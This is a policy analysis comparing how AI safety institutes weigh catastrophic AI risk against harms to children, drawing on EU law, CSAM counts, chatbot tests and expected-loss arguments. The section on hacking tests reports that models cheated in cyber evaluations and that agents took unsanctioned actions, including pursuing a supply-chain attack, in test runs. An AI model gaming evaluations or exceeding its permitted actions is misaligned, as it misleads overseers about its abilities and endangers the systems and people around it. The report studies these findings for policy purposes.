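The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale.

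High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and may consider how many people use it.

This definition settles much of the choice of risk areas before officials make any decisions. If offenders alter a small open-weight image generator to make CSAM, the harm to fundamental rights is plain, and copies of the images spread at scale. But the duty to assess systemic risk doesn't apply to that model, however many offenders use it, because it is far from the most advanced. The duty does apply to a leading developer's model, but a lawyer could still argue that producing such images is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because much weaker models can do it too. The best reply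 is that the definition also mentions reach, and that a model with hundreds of millions of users creates a larger problem.

The UK institute took up child sexual abuse material (CSAM) even though its test for choosing risk areas is similar to the AI Office's. The AI Office has less freedom to do the same when it imposes a binding duty on companies, because a company could challenge that duty in court.

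#### The code of practice

Independent experts listed the AI Act's systemic risks individually, which the Act itself doesn't do, in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and signing is the simplest way for a developer to show that it meets them. The experts required every signatory with a model in this class to assess four risks. Three are familiar: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyber offence; and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation, in which the model helps to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

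The code mentions CSAM only as an example within the wider types of risk that a developer should consider. This gives CSAM a weaker position than cyber offence, which a developer must always treat as a systemic risk. A developer has to consider CSAM when it lists possible systemic risks, but may then conclude that the risk from its own model is not systemic.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included large-scale illegal discrimination in its list of compulsory risks. The third draft, published in March 2025, made that risk optional. CSAM was never on the compulsory list. The Act's wording stayed the same between the two drafts, so the change shows that its definition left the drafters some discretion. They could have argued for including CSAM on fundamental rights grounds, but they chose to keep the compulsory list close to the abilities of the most advanced models.

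The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had two commitments for providers of general-purpose models and 16 more that applied only if the model had systemic risk.

A further difficulty with companion chatbots is that the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is relevant to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". A companion chatbot is a system, made of a model plus a personality, a memory, an interface and perhaps an age check. Model developers should still consider foreseeable software around their models, but a small company that turns someone else's model into a flirtatious companion for teenagers has no duties under this chapter.

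The code describes harmful manipulation as a strategic distortion of behaviour aimed at large populations or people who make important decisions. A chatbot that slides into harmful encouragement of one unhappy user after another doesn't fit this description, because it has no strategy and no chosen target. This compulsory heading was written more with elections in mind than adolescents, but a developer that wanted to study such a chatbot could do so under the code's wider types of risk.

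The AI Office's spending has followed the same list. In 2025 the office offered about €9 million in contracts for technical help with evaluating models. Four of the six lots matched the four compulsory risks, a fifth covered "sociotechnical" risks, and the last was for software to test agents. The fifth could include work on children, but no lot was specifically about them.

The AI Act does address harms to children. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age and are likely to cause significant harm. National authorities do most of the enforcement, while the AI Office supervises some systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The Act therefore handles harms to children through product rules and catastrophic risk through model testing. The British government divides them in roughly the same way, but EU lawmakers would have to amend the Act to change the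 division.

One advantage of that stability is that a minister who dislikes a subject can't remove it from the Act with a speech, as ministers removed bias from the UK institute's work. But good new evidence that companion chatbots damage attachment would not by itself make the damage a systemic risk. Somebody would first have to show that it came from the abilities of the most advanced models, which might be the wrong test for harm to lonely children.

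### Six other institutes

South Korea is the other case where a statute matters. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an institute to help protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI and to maintain trust in the technology. That mandate covers both a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm and the victim of a biological attack. It is too broad to set priorities, and the law doesn't rank these harms, so the institute and the ministry above it decide which to focus on.

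Australia came closest to promising work on both catastrophic risk and harms to children. When the government announced its institute in November 2025, it said the institute would look at "upstream" risks, which arise from how developers build models and what the models can do, and "downstream" harms to people who encounter AI in ordinary life. Harms to children fit naturally in the downstream category, but Australia has a long-established online safety regulator, so the institute has less reason to start with them.

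Japan's institute published a testing guide in September 2024 with ten headings, including harmful output, manipulation, fairness, privacy and security. The guide does little to separate catastrophic from everyday risks, since offensive language and information useful to terrorists both come under harmful output. No heading is specific to children, though a tester could add CSAM or self-harm to harmful output without changing the guide.

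Singapore chose a university centre as its AI safety institute. The centre works on testing, safer model design, content assurance and governance. Content assurance includes tracing where images came from, which might help police identify AI-made CSAM. The institute has put much of its effort into studying how models behave in Asian languages and cultures. This small institute chose a subject that larger ones had neglected, and that falls under neither catastrophic risk nor harms to children.

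India's institute, announced in January 2025, works through a network of universities and other partners. The government called for projects on subjects including bias, privacy, deepfake detection and the testing of AI systems. Deepfake detection is the closest of these to child protection. Weapons and loss of control were much less prominent than in Britain, so a programme can place less emphasis on catastrophic risk without focusing on children.

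The Canadian institute lets researchers choose some of its risk areas. Canada launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and divided its work between projects directed by the government and projects that academics propose through CIFAR, a research organisation. Two of the early CIFAR networks studied fake evidence in courts and AI's poor handling of some dialects. A Canadian professor who wanted to study companion chatbots could submit a proposal without first having to persuade a security ministry. But if nobody applied, the subject could go unstudied even though nobody had decided against it.

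There is no clear evidence that any of these six institutes has published a dedicated programme of tests on harms to children. Several publish part of their work only in their own languages, and some are very new, so the lack of evidence is a weaker sign that no such programme exists than its absence from CAISI's long list of announcements.

### The international network

Ten members, including the EU, launched a network of institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST gives its current name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which no longer includes the word "safety".

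The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first chose to focus on synthetic content, a choice relatively favourable to children. At the network's launch, governments and a charitable foundation announced more than $11 million for research on the subject. The announcement named the creation and distribution of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the dangers, but did not reserve any of the money for research on it. Researchers may have received less than the sum announced, because part of it was to come from the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration dismantled the following year.

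The joint tests had a different focus. In the first, members tried out a shared method for testing a model's academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. The second compared safeguards across ten languages, using harm categories such as privacy, crime and intellectual property. The third, in July 2025, tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity overlaps with catastrophic risk, but none of the three was mainly about mass-casualty weapons, and none was about children.

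Practical constraints probably explain why the institutes' joint tests cover translation errors and fraud rather than biological weapons or CSAM. Tests for biological weapons depend on knowledge that governments won't share with nine partners. Tests for CSAM are constrained by criminal laws on making and possessing the images, which differ between countries. Tests for translation errors and fraud raise neither problem, so a dozen laboratories can rerun the same test and compare results. Long conversations between a chatbot and a simulated teenager would also be fairly easy to share, and members would have a good reason to run them together because teenagers talk about distress differently across cultures.

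In the table below, a subject that "could fit" is one that the mandate's wording allows but doesn't name.

| Body | Legal basis | Catastrophic risks covered | Harms to children covered | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Commerce Department decision; bill in Congress | Cyber, biological, chemical | None named; no published work found | Demonstrable risk to national security |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear; cyber; loss of control | CSAM named in the code, but not compulsory to assess as systemic | Risk specific to the most capable models, with effects at scale |
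| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Could fit | Could fit; no dedicated programme found | Protecting life, body, property and trust |
| Australia | Government decision | Could fit under upstream risks | Could fit under downstream harms; no dedicated programme found | Both model risks and effects on people |
| Japan | Government decision | Information useful to terrorists | Could fit under harmful output; no dedicated programme found | Ten headings for testing |
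| Singapore | Government decision | Could fit under testing | Could fit under content assurance; no dedicated programme found | Gaps in testing, especially across languages |
| India | Government decision | Not prominent | Deepfake detection is related; no dedicated programme found | Government calls for projects |
| Canadian institute | Government decision | Could fit | Could fit; no dedicated programme found | Government requests and researchers' proposals |
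| International network | Agreement between members | Cyber, in part | CSAM named in the 2024 research funding; no joint test found | Probably, what members can test together |

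## How large each harm is and how well it is measured

An institute that prioritizes severe harms needs to know roughly how severe each one is. For catastrophic risk, most of the public evidence comes from tests of what AI models can do. For harms to children, it comes from counts of illegal images, reports to hotlines, surveys, and tests of consumer chatbots. Several of the best-known figures measure something narrower than the people quoting them assume, and the largest American figure turned out to measure mostly something else.

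### Tests of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute measures hacking ability by the length of task that a model can complete, as *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains. The tasks are self-contained, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then works out how long a task can be before the model's success rate drops below 80 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the limit was 16 minutes.

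In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length doubles every eight months. In February 2026, it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. That raises the implied growth from almost threefold a year to almost sixfold. Leaving out any single model changes the newer estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups have found similar rates with different tasks. By the institute's calculation, METR's results on software engineering imply a doubling every 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, estimated 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

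Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did so well that the institute could no longer measure them properly. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tasks give only a lower bound on its ability. The institute left open whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

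The scores could be too low or too high. The institute caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. An attacker who used more tokens would get more out of the same model. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. If testers miss a shortcut, they credit the model with a skill it did not use.

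Tests on simulated networks come closer to a real attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on another network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. But both networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to obtain. These results don't show that the model could shut down a well-defended hospital network, though not every hospital has good defences.

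Once a leading developer's model can do something, cheaper and less controlled models usually follow. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If that gap holds, a developer's safeguards on its strongest model delay wide access to a hacking skill by about half a year.

### Tests on biology

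There is less public evidence on biology. On 26 October 2026 the AI Security Institute published two studies. In one, it tested whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do this, restricting access to the original tools does less to prevent misuse. In the other, it examined how well filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effect might not last if somebody else trained the models further.

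Both studies concern only tools and safeguards. To cause a pandemic, someone would also need materials, laboratory skill and a way to release the pathogen, and would have to avoid getting caught. Better evidence would come from uplift trials, in which some people attempt a harmless but similar laboratory task with a model's help and others attempt it without.

The institute keeps the details of this work private, so it may know much more than it has published. The secrecy is sensible, but it means outsiders have better measurements of hacking than of biological weapons, even though a pathogen is a more plausible way to kill millions of people.

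### Why a capability is not a frequency

To get from a test score to the chance of a disaster, one needs several other numbers. For deliberate attacks, the expected number of catastrophes per year is roughly:

*serious attempts per year × share that succeed × share of successes that cause catastrophic damage*

Capability tests only partly help to estimate what share of attempted attacks succeed, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. The tests don't measure how many people want to try one.

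The unknown terms can easily matter more than the known one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI help raises the success rate to 4 per cent. With 50 serious attempts a year and one success in 100 turning out catastrophic, a catastrophe would happen about every 50 years. With 5 attempts a year and one success in 10,000 turning out catastrophic, it would happen about every 50,000 years. No test of a model could show which of these cases is closer to reality.

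Near misses are better evidence in one respect, because they show what AI systems do as well as what they can do. Both incidents of July 2026 were near misses. One was the Hugging Face break-in, and the other was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. The institute has since examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pursued such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

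The figure of 10 in 122 comes from runs in which the institute set agents a hacking challenge and gave them internet access, so it does not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. The institute believes no real-world harm resulted, but with zero harmful events in 122 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4 per cent per run, using the conventional 95 per cent limit. Even a rate far too low to show up in 122 runs could mean many harmful events if companies ran agents millions of times.

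Aviation regulators can learn from near misses partly because they also have data on crashes, so they can estimate how often a near miss becomes a crash. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can calculate that rate for AI. The known incidents may also be unrepresentative, since OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only from the victim, and other victims may not have noticed that they were attacked.

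Because no one knows how often AI catastrophes normally happen (the base rate), people often use expert forecasts instead. Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe this century run from well below 1 per cent to well above 10 per cent, and a few researchers go much higher. The forecasts vary partly because they cover different outcomes, such as human extinction, humanity permanently losing control of its future, or the death of a tenth of the population. But forecasters also disagree widely when they answer the same question, and there are no past cases to show whose judgement is better. A good record of predicting next year's benchmark scores shows some skill, but not necessarily at predicting an unprecedented event decades away. The forecasts are useful evidence that informed people take the risk seriously, but poor evidence of whether it is 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

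### Sexual abuse imagery made with AI

Investigators can count actual cases of abuse imagery. The best-known British figure comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a hotline that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and works to get it removed. According to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), IWF analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024.

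The 14 per cent rise is misleading because it combines two very different trends. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, more than 40 per cent of the 2025 total. Still images apparently fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to about 4,600, if the foundation counted both years in the same way. The total is also a poor measure of harm because it counts a photograph and a severe video as one item each. The foundation placed 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos.

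The IWF's count also includes only what its analysts found. A hotline can't find images that offenders make on their own computers and never post, so the true number is certainly higher. The trend is less certain, because the count could rise or fall with how long analysts spend on this material and where they look. The IWF campaigns for compulsory testing of AI models before release, which gives it a reason to emphasise the growth, though that doesn't make its counts wrong.

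#### The estimate of 1.2 million children

Surveys can include children whose images no hotline has received. UNICEF's statement *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reported that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The figure comes from a project with Interpol and ECPAT International, which campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children.

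Researchers surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country. They then estimated the total number of children affected from the share who said this had happened to them, United Nations population figures, and estimates of how many children use the internet.

UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), a later report from the agency's research office, gives the wording of the survey question. Children rated how often in the past year "someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". The researchers counted every answer except "never" as a yes. They estimated that this had happened to 1.1 million children in nine countries, with national rates from 0.4 per cent in Montenegro to 4.3 per cent in North Macedonia. Because this report covers two fewer countries than the earlier one, its smaller total doesn't mean that UNICEF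 has lowered its estimate.

Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico make up 86 per cent of the 1.1 million. In Pakistan 1.2 per cent of children said yes, which would be about a dozen of the 1,000 or so in the sample, and the national estimate of 280,000 is based on those few answers. By a simple calculation, sampling error alone means Pakistan's figure could be anywhere from about 150,000 to 490,000. The 1.1 million total is therefore good evidence that the problem affects hundreds of thousands of children, but its second digit is not reliable.

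A bigger sample would not fix other errors. UNICEF Innocenti points out that children may not know that such images of them exist, and some who do know will not tell an interviewer. Others may have said yes because of a rumour or an image edited without AI. The undercount is probably larger than the overcount, but nobody has measured either.

In the survey's nine countries, about 800,000 children also reported an older form of abuse, in which somebody shared sexual images of them without permission. More children reported AI-made images, but most of the difference comes from Pakistan, where the estimates are 280,000 for AI-made images and 28,000 for the older form. It would be unwise to generalise from one country with so few positive answers.

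The effect of such images on children is harder to establish. Across 21 countries, UNICEF Innocenti found that children who had experienced sexual exploitation or abuse through technology were four times as likely as their peers to self-harm. This association doesn't show that the abuse caused the self-harm, since children who were already struggling may have been easier targets. The study's measure of abuse also leaves out AI-made images, which researchers asked about only in the later surveys. Interviews suggest that fake images can cause as much shame and fear as real ones. This is plausible, but interviews can't show how often it happens.

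#### What inflates the American count

In the United States, online platforms must report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline, a service run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The CyberTipline received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gave a total of more than 1.5 million for 2025, on its face a three-hundredfold rise in two years.

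Amazon's AI division had filed 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-linked reports. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half of the year came from Amazon, which was checking data it planned to use for training AI models against digital fingerprints of known CSAM. By Amazon's account, none of its reports involved AI-generated material. But the reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for anything from a newly generated image to an old photograph in a training set. For six months, newspapers and senators treated the total as evidence of large numbers of AI-made images.

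Many of the files may not have been abuse material, because Amazon had set its scanner to flag doubtful matches, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives". Its reports also lacked the details that police would need. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), an NCMEC official called the company "really an outlier" and said it had given almost no information about where the material came from. Amazon said in a statement to Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it was not aware of its models ever generating CSAM, and that scans of training data cannot provide as much detail as its consumer services can.

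NCMEC has since changed its headline figure for 2025 to "more than 400,000", in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, with this breakdown:

| What the report involved | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users attempting to generate CSAM | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI tools to existing CSAM | 145,000+ |
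| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000+ |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 200,000+ |

Half of the remaining reports are therefore still unexplained. Only about 7,000 clearly involve someone generating or possessing AI-made material, which is under 2 per cent of the new total and about 0.5 per cent of the old one.

Pfefferkorn's January 2026 conclusion that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume" was fair at the time but now looks too optimistic. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos in reports as AI-generated, while the reporting companies labelled only about 11,000. Even without Amazon's 1.1 million reports, AI-linked reports rose about sixfold in 2025, though some of that rise could come from companies looking harder.

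NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-made CSAM whom investigators identified in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. This is NCMEC's smallest figure but may be its most reliable, because each victim is known to be a real child, which no one can confirm for most of the 1.5 million reports. It is a minimum, since UNICEF Innocenti found that children took fewer than 1 per cent of cases of online sexual abuse to the police, a social worker or a helpline.

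### When a chatbot's safeguards fail

Evidence about chatbots can range in strength from a test showing that a safeguard failed, to a family's allegation in court that a chatbot harmed their child, to research demonstrating that chatbots cause harm. Most of the public evidence is about safeguards, because anyone with an account can test them.

The most detailed recent test is *ChatGPT for Teens*, by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Its Youth AI Safety Institute, which is not a government body, entered more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s.

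Testers entered 450 prompts over several weeks on an account registered to a 13-year-old, and the parent's account received two alerts. Child psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The alerts can't be scored as 2 successes out of 251, because the prompts covered many mental health conditions, while OpenAI promises alerts only for suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders, and few parents would want a separate alert for every message. One alert concerned suicide or self-harm and the other disordered eating, and each arrived within an hour of testing on the topic. A fairer criticism is that neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and that no more came as the testers continued.

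Another part of the test, in which testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked them to parents' accounts, looks worse for OpenAI. In conversations of up to an hour, the supposed teenager talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Common Sense Media checked, found that some accounts had been linked for longer than that and others for less, and stood by its interpretation. Only the accounts linked for longer are a fair test of the alert system, and Common Sense Media did not say how many there were. Parents should also know about a three-hour gap in protection, but OpenAI mentioned it on its help pages only after the test.

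The results on crisis referrals don't depend on linking. For a fixed set of 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33 per cent before the launch to 23 per cent after it. The share that offered any professional resource fell from 77 to 74 per cent, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. ChatGPT generally did not give out methods of self-harm, and its main failure was that some replies did not direct teenagers to professional help.

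OpenAI disputes this finding too. In *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026), the company says its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period. Both claims could be true, because real teenagers don't send the same mixture of messages as the testers. OpenAI has the better sample but hasn't published the data, so outsiders can check only Common Sense Media's weaker evidence. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it did not calculate how often its scorers agreed with each other, and that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing.

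The two sides also disagree about age prediction, which is supposed to move children with adult accounts to the teenage version. Testers posed as young teenagers on adult accounts for seven days and gave their age as 13, but ChatGPT never switched them over. OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks. The test was therefore too short to show whether the system works, but it did show that a 13-year-old can go a week without the full protections.

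Chatbots from several companies have this problem. Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that all four consistently missed signs of mental health conditions in teenagers. In a study supported by the UK institute, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, held 180 conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that about one in thirty replies from mainstream systems was high-risk, that companion chatbots did worse than general assistants, and that harmful replies became more likely as conversations went on. Each conversation had at most ten prompts, far fewer than the hundreds a lonely teenager might send.

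None of these tests involved a child. A missed referral in a test is a good reason to fix the fault, but it doesn't show how many children have been harmed.

### From using a chatbot to harm

Surveys show how many children could be exposed. The regulator Ofcom published research in November 2026 alongside *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on AI companions. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) summarises the research, which surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17. Of those who use the internet, 81 per cent had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of these chatbot users, 53 per cent used one for schoolwork and 9 per cent, or about 7 per cent of all internet-using children in the age group, used one for company or someone to talk to.

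Other surveys give higher figures, largely because they ask different questions. In *Me, myself & AI* (2025), by the British online safety charity Internet Matters, 35 per cent of children who used chatbots said that talking to one felt like talking to a friend, and 12 per cent said they had nobody else to talk to. The 35 per cent may include children who find a homework helper friendly but don't use it for company. In *Do AI Companions Understand?*, McStay and Bakir (2026) surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who already used AI companions and found that most thought AI companions understood them. The survey can't show whether users differ from other teenagers because it included only users.

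These figures measure use and belief. Ofcom's discussion paper suggests the damage may come from how a relationship with a chatbot develops over months, even if no single message is harmful. This is plausible, but a one-time survey can't test it.

Lawsuits and court orders concern actual children. Maria Raine, whose son died by suicide and whose family has sued OpenAI, alleges that ChatGPT did nothing despite knowing that her son was suicidal and had a plan, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. A case like this can bring out the full record of what a chatbot said, which a survey can't. The court still has to decide what would have happened without the chatbot, and one case can't show how common such deaths are. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving chatbots, according to TechRepublic's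 *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, but the order doesn't show how many children chatbots have harmed.

To show that chatbots have a causal effect, researchers need to compare children who use them with similar children who don't. Simply comparing users with non-users can mislead. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on loneliness, that 100 of 1,000 children are lonely, and that 30 per cent of the lonely children and 10 per cent of the others use a chatbot for company. Then 25 per cent of users are lonely, compared with 8 per cent of non-users. This threefold difference arises only because lonely children were more likely to seek out chatbots. The same comparison can also hide a benefit, if chatbots help lonely children a little but users remain lonelier than non-users on average.

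Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random. In two experiments published in October 2026, researchers randomly assigned 14,779 British adults to groups. Those in the treatment groups talked to a persuasive AI for about seven minutes on average, and the researchers then compared the groups' real decisions, such as whether they signed a petition. Assigning a distressed 13-year-old to a chatbot that might make things worse would be unethical, but researchers could randomly give some families better safeguards, or follow the same children for several years. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) recommended that the UK institute collect long-term data on the use of AI companions through interviews, surveys, data donated by users, figures from companies and controlled experiments.

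### Comparing the two bodies of evidence

Evidence on catastrophic risk and evidence on harms to children are easier to compare when they are of the same type. A model completing a simulated cyberattack and a chatbot failing to mention a hotline are both test results, so anyone who dismisses one because nobody was hurt should also dismiss the other.

| Type of evidence | Catastrophic risk | Abuse imagery | Chatbots and children |
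|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in a test | Detailed for hacking, thinner in public for biology | Little of it public | Detailed for some products |
| Recorded events | Break-ins by AI agents, none catastrophic | Thousands of items and over 275 identified victims | Individual cases, some in court |
| Number of people affected | None by a catastrophe so far | About 1.1 million children in nine countries, from a survey | Millions of users, but an unknown number harmed |
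| Main gap | How often a capability would lead to disaster | How much abuse AI adds to what would have happened anyway | Whether chatbots cause net harm, and to whom |

Abuse imagery has the best evidence of the three. A sexual image of a real child is itself a harm, so proving harm doesn't require a long-term study. How much AI adds to the total is unknown, since some of these offenders would have abused children or shared other images without it. For chatbots, it is uncertain whether the average effect is even harmful, because some children may get comfort or good advice from the same product that fails others in a crisis.

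AI capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk are measured precisely and have been rising quickly, but there is no base rate for the catastrophes themselves because there is no record of past ones. A well-funded research programme could narrow the uncertainty about chatbots' harm to children within a few years. More funding would also improve tests of AI's hacking and biology capabilities, but it could not supply the missing base rate. The closest substitute is to track whether smaller events of the same kind, such as AI-assisted attacks that caused outages, become more frequent or severe. This works better for cyberattacks, which are already common, than for biological attacks or loss of control.

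## The case for concentrating on catastrophic risk

Without a base rate, the argument for putting almost everything into preventing an AI catastrophe can't rest on a count of past deaths. It rests on how large the loss could be and on what a state institute can do that others can't:

1. The possible loss is far larger than the loss from other harms, and it may be irreversible.
2. An institute has a comparative advantage in this work because of its security clearances, its classified information about threats and its early access to models.
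3. Few other public bodies can do the work, whereas regulators, police and charities already protect children.
4. The work must come before the first disaster, because there may be no chance to learn from it.
5. Therefore an institute should spend nearly all its effort on catastrophic risk.

The people who defend this line of thought have mostly argued for one premise or another, and rarely for the conclusion.

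### Premise 1: the size of the loss

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report, gives the fullest defence of the first premise in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He argues that some outcomes, such as human extinction, would be so bad that they deserve special attention, if only to make sure that their probability is tiny.

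The usual way to compare a rare, huge harm with a common, smaller one is to multiply the size of each by its probability, which gives the expected loss. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI-assisted event that kills one million people has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. This is an average over many years, in almost all of which nobody dies. The chance of avoiding the event for 30 years is about 97 per cent, so an institute could go that long without one even if it had prevented nothing.

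The 0.1 per cent is the disputed figure. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the British parliament, reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. If credible estimates range from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent a year, the expected loss could be from 100 to 10,000 deaths a year.

The risk should be judged by the average of the estimates rather than the middle one. If 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent are equally plausible, their average is 0.37 per cent, which means 3,700 expected deaths, with the highest estimate contributing most of that total. Uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to ignore the risk. But equal weights are also a guess, and the result depends mostly on the weight given to the highest estimate. Someone who gave that estimate a 5 per cent chance of being right, and the lowest 95 per cent, would expect about 600 deaths.

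Critics call the argument for concentrating on catastrophic risk guesswork. SCL reported that a House of Lords committee concluded in 2024 that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee's list of nearer risks included child sexual exploitation material. Other critics compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. Bengio replies that the probabilities of catastrophe aren't tiny. In a survey from December 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5 per cent.

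That reply only partly works. A 5 per cent risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.05 per cent a year. Across eight billion people, that is four million expected deaths a year, and it would still be 40,000 if the researchers' answer were a hundred times too high. When the stakes are this large, the conclusion hardly depends on the evidence, which is a large part of the objection to Pascal's wager. Bengio accepts that survey answers alone can't drive policy, and also relies on arguments about how a very capable system could acquire dangerous goals. The case for an institute's work is stronger if it rests on events that kill thousands or millions, where better evidence could change the answer.

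Irreversibility is another reason to concentrate on catastrophic risk. A government that neglects a reversible harm can limit the damage by changing course once it notices the mistake, but it can't undo a permanent loss. If two harms have the same expected size, it makes sense to guard against the irreversible one first.

The argument from irreversibility applies only to losses from which society as a whole can't recover. A child's suicide is permanent, and an abuse image may circulate for the rest of the victim's life, but society can still learn from these harms and protect other children. Loss of control fits the argument best, because an AI system that people can't stop might also prevent them from correcting their mistake. An engineered pandemic could come close. A cyberattack on hospitals could kill many people, but the country could rebuild its computer systems. The argument therefore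 gives the least support to work on cyberattacks, on which the UK institute has published its most detailed measurements.

### How much of the loss an institute could prevent

An expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year doesn't mean that an institute could save 1,000 lives a year. For its testing to prevent a disaster, four things have to be true:

- The danger comes from a model that the institute was able to test.
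- The testers find the weakness.
- The developer repairs it, and the repair holds.
- Nobody else would have found it in time.

If each condition independently held a third of the time, testing would remove only about 1 per cent of the risk. Suppose the same staff could instead prevent 20 deaths a year, also an invented number, by finding faults in chatbots that encourage self-harm.

| Yearly chance of an event killing one million people | Expected deaths a year | Deaths prevented by removing 1% of the risk | Share of the risk to remove to prevent 20 deaths |
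|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.2% |

With these numbers, the staff would save more lives by working on chatbots if either of the lower estimates were right. If the highest were right, they would save five times as many lives by working on catastrophic risk as by working on chatbots. The table counts only deaths, so it leaves out most of the suffering that sexual abuse causes.

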